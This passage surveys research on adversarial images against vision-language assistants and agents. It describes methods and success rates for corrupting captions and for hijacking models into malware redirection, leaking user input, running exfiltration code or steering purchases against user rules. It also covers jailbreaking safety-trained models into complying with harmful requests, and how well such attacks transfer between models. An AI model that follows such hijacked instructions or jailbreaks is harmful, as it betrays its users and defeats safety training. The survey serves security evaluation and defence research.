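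Untargeted attacks at 1/255 mostly produced fluent captions of the wrong thing. A line of elephants was captioned as a kitten, and a photo of bananas as "A pug in an onion". At 4/255, some captions just repeated a phrase such as "spider web". The fluent errors are probably more dangerous, since a user who can't see the picture well has no way to spot them.

### LLaVA under a stronger attack

Schlarmann and colleagues extended the tests to LLaVA-1.5 in 2024 and improved the attack. For each photo, they ran 100 iterations against each of its five human captions, using low-precision arithmetic to save time. They dropped a COCO photo from the attack once its score fell below 10, then ran slower, full-precision attacks on the remaining photos. For questions, they attacked the five most common human answers and then tried to force the replies "maybe" and "word". The table gives CIDEr scores for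 the two caption datasets and accuracy in per cent for the two question datasets, all with the undefended CLIP encoder.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5, unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 79.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 60.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
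| TextVQA (questions about text in the picture) | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 2/255, LLaVA's CIDEr score of 4.0 means its captions match the photo about as well as human captions of other photos would. Schlarmann and Hein had found an average score of 3.0 after shuffling 1,000 human captions among their photos.

All 150 targeted attempts on LLaVA succeeded at 2/255 with 10,000 iterations, but many failed with 500. The 500-iteration attack always worked when the target sentence was an insult, but it worked on 11 of 25 photos when the target was a false claim about vaccines followed by a web address. Sentences containing an address or code tended to need more iterations, perhaps because the model assigns such strings a low probability to begin with. Doubling the perturbation budget to 4/255 let the attack produce every sentence on every photo in 500 iterations.

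A defence that only slows the attack can therefore pass a test that stops too early. One safeguard is to add iterations until the attack's success rate levels off. In the 2023 experiment, the rate was still rising at 5,000 iterations. Schlarmann and colleagues used the full 10,000 when they tested LLaVA with robust encoders, and a later section covers those tests.

### One image for any question

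These attacks fitted each image to one prompt, but an attacker who publishes a picture can't know what the user will ask about it. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, addressed this with a method called behaviour matching. The attacker first defines a behaviour B, a rule that gives the desired reply for any user text c. The method then searches for a single image that makes the model M follow the rule across a large set C of texts:

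$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x', c),\, B(c)\big)$$

The loss 𝓛 is cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens of the desired reply. For most behaviours, C was a public collection of 52,000 varied instructions. The team attacked a version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 Chat. They optimised each image for up to 12 hours on one graphics processor and tested it on 1,000 instructions not used in the optimisation.

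The attacks targeted four behaviours. In the first, the model answers every prompt with a fixed sentence that directs the user to a malware site. In the second, it copies the user's input into a command that emails it to the attacker. This is harder because the output has to change with the input while the surrounding code stays exactly right. In the third, the model complies with harmful requests, which the next section covers. In the fourth, it answers as though the Eiffel Tower were now in Rome.

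Writing thousands of example replies for the false fact would be laborious, so the team let the model generate its own targets. They typed an instruction p ("the Eiffel Tower is now located in Rome", in essence) in front of each user text, showed the model an ordinary image I, and recorded the probabilities it gave to every possible next token:

$$B(c) = M(I,\, p + c)$$

The altered image then had to reproduce those probabilities without the typed instruction. Probabilities carry more information than finished replies. If the user asks for the capital of the United States, the instruction about Rome leaves the answer unchanged but still shifts the probabilities slightly, and the optimiser can use that shift.

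| Budget | Fixed sentence (%) | Leaked user text (%) | False fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 5 |
| 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 10 |
| 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 40 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 85 |

The attack was weakest at implanting the false fact. It reached 85% only when the image was unconstrained, and the 5% at 8/255 is one answer out of 20. When the attack worked, though, the model did more than repeat the false fact. Asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber.

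The zeros at 2/255 seem to contradict the 150 successes out of 150 at the same budget, but the tasks and optimisers differ. An image that has to work for a thousand different questions has less freedom than one made for a single prompt. Bailey and colleagues also used plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, and their results suggest that it missed better images. Leaking succeeded 80% of the time at 4/255 but only 73% at 8/255, although every image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so the true optimum at 8/255 can't be worse. The zeros are therefore poor evidence that 2/255 is safe.

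The same team tested how much of the picture an attacker needs to control, since a website operator might control only one image on a page. A 60-by-60-pixel square in a fixed place, covering 7% of the picture, produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time. If the square could appear anywhere, it had to cover about half the picture. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) later attacked dedicated captioning models by changing much less of the picture. Changes to 7 of 577 image patches, reusable on any photo, produced the attacker's caption in 94–96% of cases.

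Text attacks on the same LLaVA did worse. An automated search for 32 tokens of gibberish to append to the user's message made the model output the fixed sentence exactly in 13.5% of cases and never made it leak the user's text correctly. Many of the failures contained the sentence followed by stray words, so requiring an exact match explains part of the gap. Images are also easier to optimise, because an optimiser can follow the gradient by changing pixel values slightly but has to replace a token outright.

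### What carries over to another assistant

Whether an image made for one assistant works on another depends on what the attacker wants. When Schlarmann's team exchanged altered photos between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, the captions got worse in both directions, with CIDEr scores of 25.5 for LLaVA and 8.3 for OpenFlamingo. The team did not test whether an image that makes one model produce a chosen sentence also makes the other produce it.

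Bailey and colleagues tested transfer between a different pair of models and found none. Images that made LLaVA write the fixed sentence never worked on BLIP-2, another open vision-language model, and the reverse attack also failed. Optimising one image on both LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, gave success rates of 99.8% and 80.6% on those two but 0% on BLIP-2. The image made the target sentence somewhat more likely on BLIP-2, but not enough for it to appear. Requiring an exact string is a demanding test of transfer, since a near miss scores the same as no effect. Preventing a second model from recognising the photo correctly is much easier than making it output particular words.

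### Assistants that act on what they see

The leaked email in *Image Hijacks* was hypothetical, because the LLaVA model tested had no email account. Agents now read screenshots and control browsers, phones or whole computers, so a wrong output can lead to a wrong action. Agents are also harder to attack, because the attacker may control only one small picture on a full screen, and the software around the model resizes, labels and interprets what passes through it.

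Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, worked out these constraints for agents that operate a computer. Their altered image could sit in a desktop wallpaper or a social media post until the agent took a screenshot. Before the model sees the screen, a separate program draws numbered boxes around buttons and other items. Gradients can't pass through that program, so the attack has to find a change that leaves the boxes where they were. The target output is a short piece of code that the agent's software will run, for example to send the user's data to the attacker. The researchers report that their images worked with requests and screen layouts they had not used in the optimisation. If the code also tells the agent to share the post, the image can spread from user to user like a computer worm.

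Attackers have a plainer motive in shopping. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, simulated a merchant who wants agents to buy an expensive item despite an explicit price rule such as "buy the cheapest". Each of their 200 scenarios showed one expensive and one cheap item. The agents chose the expensive item 4% of the time when the photos were unaltered. With changes of up to 8/255 to the expensive item's photo, one agent chose it 82% of the time and another 79%. The rate was 7% with random noise of the same size and 32% with a visible "Best Deal" label.

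Their attack combined two losses. One raised the probability of the expensive item's screen coordinates, and the other moved the photo's encoder vector away from its original position and towards the average vector of 500 cheap products. Either loss alone succeeded less than half the time. The combination may work by shifting the model's attention from the price text, whose measured share fell from 0.28 to 0.11, to the picture, whose share rose from 0.32 to 0.58. In many of the written explanations that Qian and Kang inspected, the agent acknowledged the high price but still called the item good value.

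The attacker in this study knew where the item would appear on the screen, which a real merchant usually wouldn't. A separate check of the price before purchase cut the attack's success rate to 12%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 96% to 88%. Qian and Kang point out that an attacker could then target the component that reads the price.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, dropped the assumption of a known position. Hein was also an author of the 2023 study. Here the altered product could appear anywhere in a grid of five, next to competitors that the attacker had never seen. The right coordinates change with the position, so there is no fixed output to aim for. The attack instead maximises the share of the model's visual attention that falls on the product. For each relevant output token t and attention unit, with α for the attention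 weights, P for the parts of the screenshot that show the product and V for the whole screenshot, it raises

$$\log \frac{\sum_{v \in P} \alpha_{t,v}}{\sum_{v \in V} \alpha_{t,v}}$$

Across four recent open models, agents picked the altered product 83.7% of the time at 8/255, compared with 20.7% for the unaltered photo. When the attack instead aimed at a fixed target text, as the 2023 attack did, they picked it 61.1% of the time. On an imitation booking site with eight listings and smaller pictures, the new attack's success rate was lower, at 50.5%, but so was the rate for unaltered photos, at 11.2%. Asking the agent to reflect on its choice lowered the attack's success rate by 27 percentage points on one model and by almost nothing on another.

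Neither of these studies checked what a browser would do on a live site. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. Their agents choose among labelled items, and the labels change whenever the page loads differently, so during optimisation the attack repeatedly rebuilds the page with the altered picture in new places and targets whichever label the picture currently has. It also ignores the parts of the model's reply that the agent's software discards. That cut the target from 88 tokens to about 10 and raised average success from 70.4% to 91.9%, over 2,250 tasks at 16/255.

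That rate comes from page arrangements the optimiser had already seen. On new arrangements, success fell by less than 5 points in most shopping and booking scenarios and by up to 8 points where thumbnails were small. The perturbation budget is also generous. In retail tasks, the success rate was 73.2% at 8/255 and 93.8% at 16/255. In every task, the agent had ignored the item when its picture was unaltered, so none of the successes was due to chance.

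Han and colleagues also re-ran older attacks under their stricter criterion. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark of 200 adversarial web tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a 67% success rate from that work, with changes to under 5% of a page's pixels. When Han and colleagues adapted the attack and measured success by executed clicks, the rate was between 9% and 16%. Chameleon, a 2025 attack, has a published success rate of up to 84.5%, but Seip and Hein measured 31.1% and Han and colleagues 17.4%. Each team had to adapt another team's method to a different task, which may have weakened it. These figures show at least that a success rate for an agent attack is hard to interpret without knowing the task and the criterion.

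Both of the newer attacks need the weights of the agent's model or a close relative. Han and colleagues' images worked 81–94% of the time on related models, such as later versions, and 5–24% of the time on unrelated ones. Seip and Hein found almost no loss on three of four fine-tuned versions of the models they attacked, and a large drop on the fourth. Their images did barely better than unaltered ones on two small commercial models. Qian and Kang report success rates of 35–41% on older commercial models, but in a simplified test with two items and a known layout. The clearest danger is to companies that fine-tune a public model such as Qwen3-VL for their own agent. An attacker can optimise the image on the public weights, test it there as often as necessary, and upload only the version that works.

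## Images that make safety-trained assistants comply with harmful requests

Before releasing an assistant, developers usually train its language model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with a crime. In this safety training, they fine-tune the model on examples of good replies (instruction tuning), on people's preferences between replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or on both. Researchers call such a model aligned. In most of the attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo described above, a third party deceived an honest user, but in a jailbreak the attacker is usually the user, who wants an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give.

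In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether safety training still holds when an optimiser chooses the input. Nearly all evidence of harmlessness at the time came from human-written test questions, which are of little use for predicting how a model responds to the worst input.

### Text attacks that were too weak to settle the question

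The team first tested text attacks. They used two existing optimisation methods, ARCA and GBDA, to choose 30 tokens of the user's message that would make the model output a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacks could not alter the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the chosen tokens could not come directly before the reply. Against Vicuna, the safety-trained model inside the first LLaVA, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. ARCA reached 61% on LLaMA, which had no explicit safety training, and 84% on the older GPT-2. These results seemed to show that safety training was an effective defence.

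They could also mean that the attacks were poor. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that were known to have a solution. They took a text with a very predictable next token, such as "Barack", which GPT-2 almost always follows with "Obama", and tried up to a million different token sequences in front of it. A few changed the continuation. For instance, if the earlier text contains an opening bracket, the model may close the bracket instead. The rare continuation became the target, and the attacks had to find any input that produced it.

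ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. The cases used only GPT-2, which is easier to attack than a safety-trained model. Failing to find a solution with attacks that miss most solutions on an easy model does not show that a harder model is robust, so the low success rates on Vicuna had made it look safer than the evidence justified.

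The team attacked LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, another open assistant built on Vicuna, with images optimized to make the reply begin with chosen toxic words. They started from random noise and ran PGD for up to 500 steps, with practically no limit on the perturbation. The attack succeeded every time on every model. The average L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) between the starting and final images was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, but these averages suggest a factor of three to five.

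Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would break safety-trained language models too. The images proved that some vectors entering the language model defeat its safety training, but words can produce only a small fraction of the vectors that images can, and that fraction might not have included the harmful ones. The next month, Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture with a text attack that jailbroke a broad range of language models.

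### One image for many forbidden requests

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, wanted a single image that would make a model comply with whatever harmful request the user typed beside it. They collected 66 hateful sentences: 21 about one gender, 28 about one race and 17 about humanity in general. Then they searched for the image that made these sentences most probable:

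$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

Here y₁ to y₆₆ are the sentences and 𝓑 is the set of images within the budget. The formula contains neither a request nor an agreement to help. Qi and colleagues compare the method to prompt tuning, which adapts a language model to a new task by optimising its input on a few examples while keeping its weights fixed. The 66 sentences serve as examples of how a model without safety training might write.

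The researchers ran 5,000 steps of PGD, starting either from a photo of a panda, with the perturbation limited to 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255, or from random noise, with no limit. The main target was MiniGPT-4 with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. They paired each image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each, and judged by hand whether the model had complied. The table gives the percentage of replies in which it did.

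| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photo | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Image, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Image, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Image, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Optimised text, no limit | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

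Compliance also rose in the disinformation and violence columns, although none of the 66 sentences was an example of either, so the image had weakened the model's refusals in general.

Those refusals were unreliable to begin with. In the first row, MiniGPT-4 complied with about half of the requests about violence and crime when shown an ordinary image of a panda. The figures in the last column are less reliable than the others. They are all multiples of 1/30, so the category probably had only three instructions, which may be why the rate falls from 73.3% to 53.3% as the budget doubles.

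LLaVA was a harder test because Qi and colleagues used a version built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained with RLHF and was, as far as they knew, the most thoroughly aligned open language model of the time. They gave it 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations and scored the outputs with an automatic classifier. With an unaltered image, 9.2% of the outputs were toxic in at least one of six ways. With the attacked image, this rose to 30.3% with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 52.3% with a limit of 32/255. The rate rose from 34.8% to as much as 67.2% for MiniGPT-4, and from 34.2% to 61.3% for InstructBLIP, the third model.

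The size of the effect depended on how the replies were scored. On 1,000 further harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of MiniGPT-4's replies with an unaltered image and 20.7–24.7% with the attacked ones. A model trained to predict human preferences gave a very low score to 36.3% of the replies with the unaltered image and to 43.7–56.5% with the attacked ones. Neither result shows that the attacked images removed the safety training entirely.

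### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

For the bottom row of the table, Qi and colleagues replaced the image with 32 tokens of text, as many as an image occupies in MiniGPT-4. They optimised the text for the same 66 sentences over the same number of steps. The text search took about 12 times as much computation but reduced the loss less than the image attack at 16/255. The text raised the share of toxic continuations to 54.8%, about the same as that image's 53.6%, but made the model less willing to help with violence and crime than it was with no attack.

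The difference comes from the size of the smallest possible step, because a gradient reliably predicts the effects of only small changes. Pixel values can change by small amounts, since raising one from 120 to 121 still gives a valid image, and PGD can adjust all the pixels at once.

A token is one entry in a vocabulary of many thousands. The language model looks up a vector for it, and the gradient shows which way that vector should move. A small step usually ends at a point that matches no token, and the nearest real token may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts how the loss will change. The text attack therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate replacements, 50 in this experiment, and then runs the model to see which ones help.

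There are also far more possible images than short texts. Qi and colleagues count about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ different images of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Attackers can use gradients to search this larger space, which would be no advantage if they were guessing at random. The connecting layer can also turn an image into input vectors that lie between those of real words, which typed text cannot produce.

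Qi and colleagues point out that better methods of searching over discrete tokens could narrow the gap between text and image attacks, so these results don't prove that text is inherently safer.

### Hiding the forbidden subject from people but not from CLIP

The image attacks described so far need gradients through the whole assistant. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) needs only the image encoder, which for many assistants is a public copy of CLIP. The attack splits a harmful request between text that asks a vague question about the things in the picture and an image that supplies the forbidden subject. Because the text contains nothing to refuse, safety training that covered only text is unlikely to make the assistant refuse.

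An openly dangerous picture might alert a person or a filter. The attack therefore starts from a harmless image and alters it until the encoder I gives it nearly the same vector as the dangerous one:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \; \| I(x) - H_{\text{target}} \|_2$$

Shayegani and colleagues optimized images to match a target vector H in CLIP's embedding space, which usually took 10 to 15 minutes on a modest graphics processor. They compared four sources for H: a harmful phrase passed through CLIP's text encoder, a picture of the written phrase, a picture of the object, and a picture with both. They sent 6,400 queries across eight categories of prohibited content, and three annotators judged the replies without seeing the inputs.

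Attacks whose targets contained both the object and the words succeeded 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Those with targets from the text encoder succeeded less than 1% of the time on either model. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions, and the researchers suspect that an image pushed into the text region is unlike the inputs the language model was trained on. They attribute the lower rate on LLaMA-Adapter V2 to its weaker understanding of images rather than to better safety training.

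The attack combines two weaknesses. A gap in the assistant's safety training lets it answer a dangerous question when the subject arrives as a picture, and the encoder's vulnerability to perturbations lets an attacker conceal that subject. A perfectly robust encoder would prevent the concealment, but the assistant could still answer the question if the picture showed the subject openly.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attacking only the encoder also saves a lot of memory and time, though its attack is designed for evasion in general.

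### Stronger attacks on better-trained models

MiniGPT-4 often complied without an attack, so its failure might reflect poor safety training more than the power of the images. The models in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) make a better test because three of the four refused nearly everything when not attacked. For each model, the team optimised one image to make replies to any question begin with an agreeing phrase. Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak images, the third behaviour in their study, served the same purpose. One version of the new attack used a single target phrase, and another picked phrases at random from a set during optimisation. The table gives the percentage of replies that an automatic judge called unsafe.

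| Model | No attack | One phrase | Varied phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9 | 20.5 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 2.9 | 48.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4 | 48.3 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 43.2 | 87.3 |

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the target the attacker chooses. Phi, for example, looked fairly robust when the target was one phrase but failed almost completely when there were several. Rahmatullaev and colleagues report that their images beat a well-known text attack, which scored 24–40%. That comparison favours the images, because each image was made for the model under test, while the text came from an attack on other models.

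*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap between attacks. Without an attack, Qwen2-VL-7B complied with 18.4% of 315 harmful requests. An image made for this model with Qi and colleagues' method reduced the rate to 0.95%, while two newer attacks raised it to 81.6% and 97.8%. Carlini and colleagues' warning about weak text attacks therefore applies to images too.

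The newer attacks also control some of the text. The more successful one optimises a string of tokens along with the image, and the other adds a fixed instruction to the request. That instruction alone produced 15.9% compliance, so the image accounted for most of that attack's success. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which wording mattered more. One team reached 72.8% with white-box optimisation alone, 64.6% with disguised prompts alone and 91.6% with both.

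*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) offers an attention-based explanation of how such images work. When a model generates a reply, it attends heavily to the start of the prompt, which holds any safety instructions and the markers that structure the conversation. The paper adds two terms to the usual attack loss, one to lower attention to those opening tokens and one to raise attention to the image. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, this increased average success on LLaVA-1.5 from 60.4% to 80.9%. On Qwen-VL, a 2023 model, the method reached 94.4% on one set of requests, compared with 68.8% for Qi and colleagues' attack. With a budget of 8/255, it still reached 59.0%.

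To test whether the loss of attention caused the jailbreaks, Li and colleagues restored attention to the opening tokens while Qwen-VL processed the same attacked images. The attack's success rate fell from 88% to 26%, which is good evidence that these particular images depend on diverting attention. Because the attack was not adaptive, the result is only weak evidence that restoring attention would work as a defence.

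The same limitation applies to DiffPure, a defence that Qi and colleagues tried in 2023. It adds noise to an incoming image and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up. On MiniGPT-4, DiffPure reduced toxic outputs from 67.2% to between 29.9% and 39.3% for the 64/255 image, close to the 34.8% without an attack. It was less effective for the 16/255 image, where between 37.5% and 49.8% of outputs were still toxic. The researchers expected that an adaptive attack might defeat it. Schlarmann's team, by contrast, ran Qi and colleagues' attack directly against LLaVA with robust encoders, and the result is in the section on FARE.

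The newest models in these white-box tests came out in 2024. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the more recent Qwen3-VL-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of them rarely complied with a harmful request when it came alone or with an unrelated photo, so safety training has improved in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues did not run gradient attacks, so their results don't show whether the worst case has also improved. Seip and Hein steered the shopping choices of recent open models, which suggests that an attacker can still exert a lot of control through pixels.

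### From compliance to harm

A success rate measures how often replies met the study's criterion, and a reply can meet it without being likely to cause harm. Carlini and colleagues counted any output containing a chosen toxic word as a success. In a few of their text attacks, Vicuna produced the word and then said it was joking or that such language was inappropriate. They describe the harms they demonstrated as "fairly benign": insults that anyone could find online, and advice about crime too poor to be useful. They expect more capable models to give more dangerous answers.

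Cui and colleagues measured the quality of replies as well as compliance. They used StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores replies from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they are. On one benchmark, their attack on Qwen2-VL-7B had a success rate of 72.7% and an average StrongREJECT score of 0.45. If the failed attempts all scored zero, the successful ones averaged about 0.62, which means many of them had real content. The grader does not check whether instructions would work, however, so a reply can score well and still be wrong.

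The harm also depends on what the attacker could have done without the image. The white-box attacks require the model's weights, and someone with the weights of an open model can often find another open model with no safety training. Qi and colleagues used one such model, the original LLaMA, to generate their 66 hateful sentences. A jailbreak image adds little for an attacker with that option. It would matter more if it worked on a stronger, closed model, which the next section covers.

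Attackers may not always need full access to the model. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports 83.0% success on InstructBLIP with an attack that estimates the gradient instead of computing it. The attack still maximises the probability of harmful responses, so the attacker presumably needs to measure that probability, which a chat window does not show.

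The perturbation budgets are also much larger than those in attacks on CLIP. Most of these images used 16/255 or more, and some had no limit. Rahmatullaev and colleagues allowed changes of 0.1 to 0.5, or about 26/255 to 128/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A defence that guarantees safety only up to 4/255 therefore does little against users who jailbreak their own assistant, though it could still stop a stranger from hiding an attack in a normal-looking photo.

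### Does alignment require adversarial robustness?

Qi and colleagues end by asking how anyone can achieve alignment in an adversarial environment without solving adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues write that some researchers want to use alignment to prevent a catastrophe from very advanced AI, in which case a single successful attack could be devastating.

The argument behind the question has three premises: an aligned model does not produce seriously harmful output for any input; in an adversarial environment, somebody will search for the worst input; and neural networks have inputs that cause such output, which a decade of research has failed to eliminate. If all three are true, no present-day network can be aligned in an adversarial environment.

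The experiments support the third premise well for the open models tested. The first premise is much more debatable because it makes robustness part of the definition of alignment, which almost guarantees the conclusion. Alignment can also mean that a model pursues the aims its developers intended in the situations it normally encounters. A model can be aligned in this sense and still be vulnerable to jailbreak images. Such an image shows that a user with harmful aims can misuse the model, but it provides little evidence of how the model would behave when not under attack.

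A company can also add safeguards outside the model by filtering outputs, monitoring accounts and limiting what an assistant can do. Qi and colleagues accept that filters can help with online services, but they found that different filters often disagree, and nobody can enforce a filter on a model that attackers run on their own hardware. Many filters are themselves neural networks and have their own adversarial examples. Filters still make an attack harder, because the attacker has to beat the filter and the model at once, usually without access to the filter's weights.

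Robustness to small pixel changes would not be enough to stop assistants complying with harmful requests, because a robust encoder would still recognise text in an image. An attack called FigStep writes part of the harmful request as text in an image, with no optimisation. In Cui and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 44.8% of requests to Qwen2-VL-7B.

The argument is most convincing for assistants that act on strangers' images, where the user is honest and an attacker may have chosen the image. Developers of these assistants need robustness whichever definition of alignment they prefer. Qi and colleagues caution regulators who might make RLHF a standard safety requirement that safety training on text does not automatically extend to images, and that each new kind of input needs its own defences.

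## Testing whether jailbreak images carry over to other models

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer of jailbreak images between them. In 2023 there had been good reasons to expect that such images, made on open models, would work even on closed ones. Adversarial photos often transfer between image classifiers, and Zou and colleagues had computed text jailbreaks on open language models that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

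### The models, the loss and the scoring

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection of open assistants with different image encoders, language models and training data. Like LLaVA, each joins an encoder to a language model through a small connecting network. The team built 18 more by pairing six language models with three choices of encoder: CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP combined with DINOv2. This variety let them check whether jailbreak images are more likely to transfer between models that share a component.

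The attack looks for one image x that makes every model m in a set 𝓜 give a harmful reply rₙ to each harmful request qₙ:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \log p_m(r_n \mid q_n, x)$$

Schaeffer and colleagues took the requests and replies from three datasets. AdvBench had 416 training pairs, and its replies always began with "Sure" and restated the request. The second dataset also had 416 training pairs, which came from conversations in which people had deliberately provoked a language model. The researchers edited it by hand to make the replies more extreme. The third had 48,000 pairs on 51 topics, from shoplifting to chemical weapons. Claude 3 Opus wrote its requests but refused to write the replies, so the team used Llama 3 to write them and kept only those that Claude rated most harmful. Each dataset had separate requests for testing.

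A reply counted as harmful only if it would help someone with a harmful aim. Claude 3 Opus rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the team converted the ratings to a scale of 0% to 100%. These percentages measure harmfulness, not attack success rates, so a score of 50% can mean that every reply was moderately harmful, or that half were very harmful and half were refusals. They also tried two classifiers built to judge harmfulness, but these often disagreed with the team's own judgement.

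The optimiser had few constraints. It could run for 50,000 steps on an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and the paper mentions no limit on how far a pixel could change. Whether it started from random noise or a photo made no difference.

### Success on the attacked models, failure on the rest

The team first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every attack succeeded within about 500 gradient steps, and models whose language model had safety training took about as long to break as those without. But none of the jailbreak images worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model, regardless of the dataset used.

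A common way to improve transfer is to attack several surrogate models at once, in the hope that an image that jailbreaks them all exploits something they share. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight models. An image optimized against one group jailbroke all eight of its models, in about as many steps as it takes to jailbreak a single model, but failed on every model outside the group.

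Each image worked on the models used to compute it, so a weak attack doesn't explain why the images failed on other models. A different method might still have found an image that works on more models.

The researchers then tested easier cases for transfer. They used four models that started from identical weights, including the random initial weights of the connecting network, and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image computed to attack the first model raised the other three models' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model scored about 87.5%.

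Images also carried over between versions of one model saved at different points in training, but the effect faded quickly. The team computed an image on a model after one pass through its training data. After three passes, the model scored only about 40% with that image, compared with about 30% without an attack.

A small change in training completely prevented a jailbreak image from transferring between two models that began from the same weights. In the attacked model, the connecting network and language model were trained together from the start. In the second model, the connecting network was first trained alone, as in LLaVA.

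Finally, the team attacked eight of nine of these closely related models and tested the resulting image on the ninth. Scores were close to the maximum and much higher than when the team attacked only one or two models. Again, only the model with the two-stage recipe resisted the attack.

An attacker would therefore need several near-copies of the target. That is plausible if a company has fine-tuned a public model for its own product, but much less so for GPT, Claude or Gemini. Schaeffer and colleagues "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist", and add that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, which might have given very different results.

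### Two reports of successful transfer

A few months earlier, Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) had reported the opposite in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They computed images on three versions of MiniGPT-4, using 25 harmful requests, and tested them with 100 new requests on four other models. Their best success rates, which combine two images made with different random seeds, were 59% on mPLUG-Owl2 (55% with a single image), 59% on MiniGPT-v2 (41%), 33% on InstructBLIP (24%) and 28% on LLaVA (25%).

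The disagreement comes partly from different criteria of success. Niu and colleagues counted three kinds of reply as successes: harmful content that answers the request, a partial answer mixed with a description of the picture, and a rephrasing of the request with little information. Only the first kind resembles what Schaeffer's team measured. Counting only that kind, the success rate falls from 33% to 6% on InstructBLIP and from 59% to 25% on MiniGPT-v2. The rates for LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2 don't change, since all the successes on those models were of the first kind. The perturbation budget doesn't explain the disagreement, because both teams let pixels take any value.

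The more serious problem is that Niu and colleagues don't report how often the four models comply when the image is harmless. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the request from one of Niu and colleagues' showcase examples with no image, they got nearly the same answer. They also found that LLaVA normally complies about 25% of the time without an attack. The 59% on mPLUG-Owl2 is harder to dismiss, but some open models comply very readily even without an attack. In tests by Cui and colleagues, for example, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 80% of the unmodified requests in one benchmark.

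Two of Schaeffer's other objections are weaker because they conflict with the paper by Niu's team. Schaeffer says the team counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but the paper says irrelevant replies count as failures. Schaeffer also says the team started from pictures of things like grenades, which might have inflated the success rate, but the paper describes starting from plain grey. Even without these objections, the missing baseline leaves the size of the images' effect unknown.

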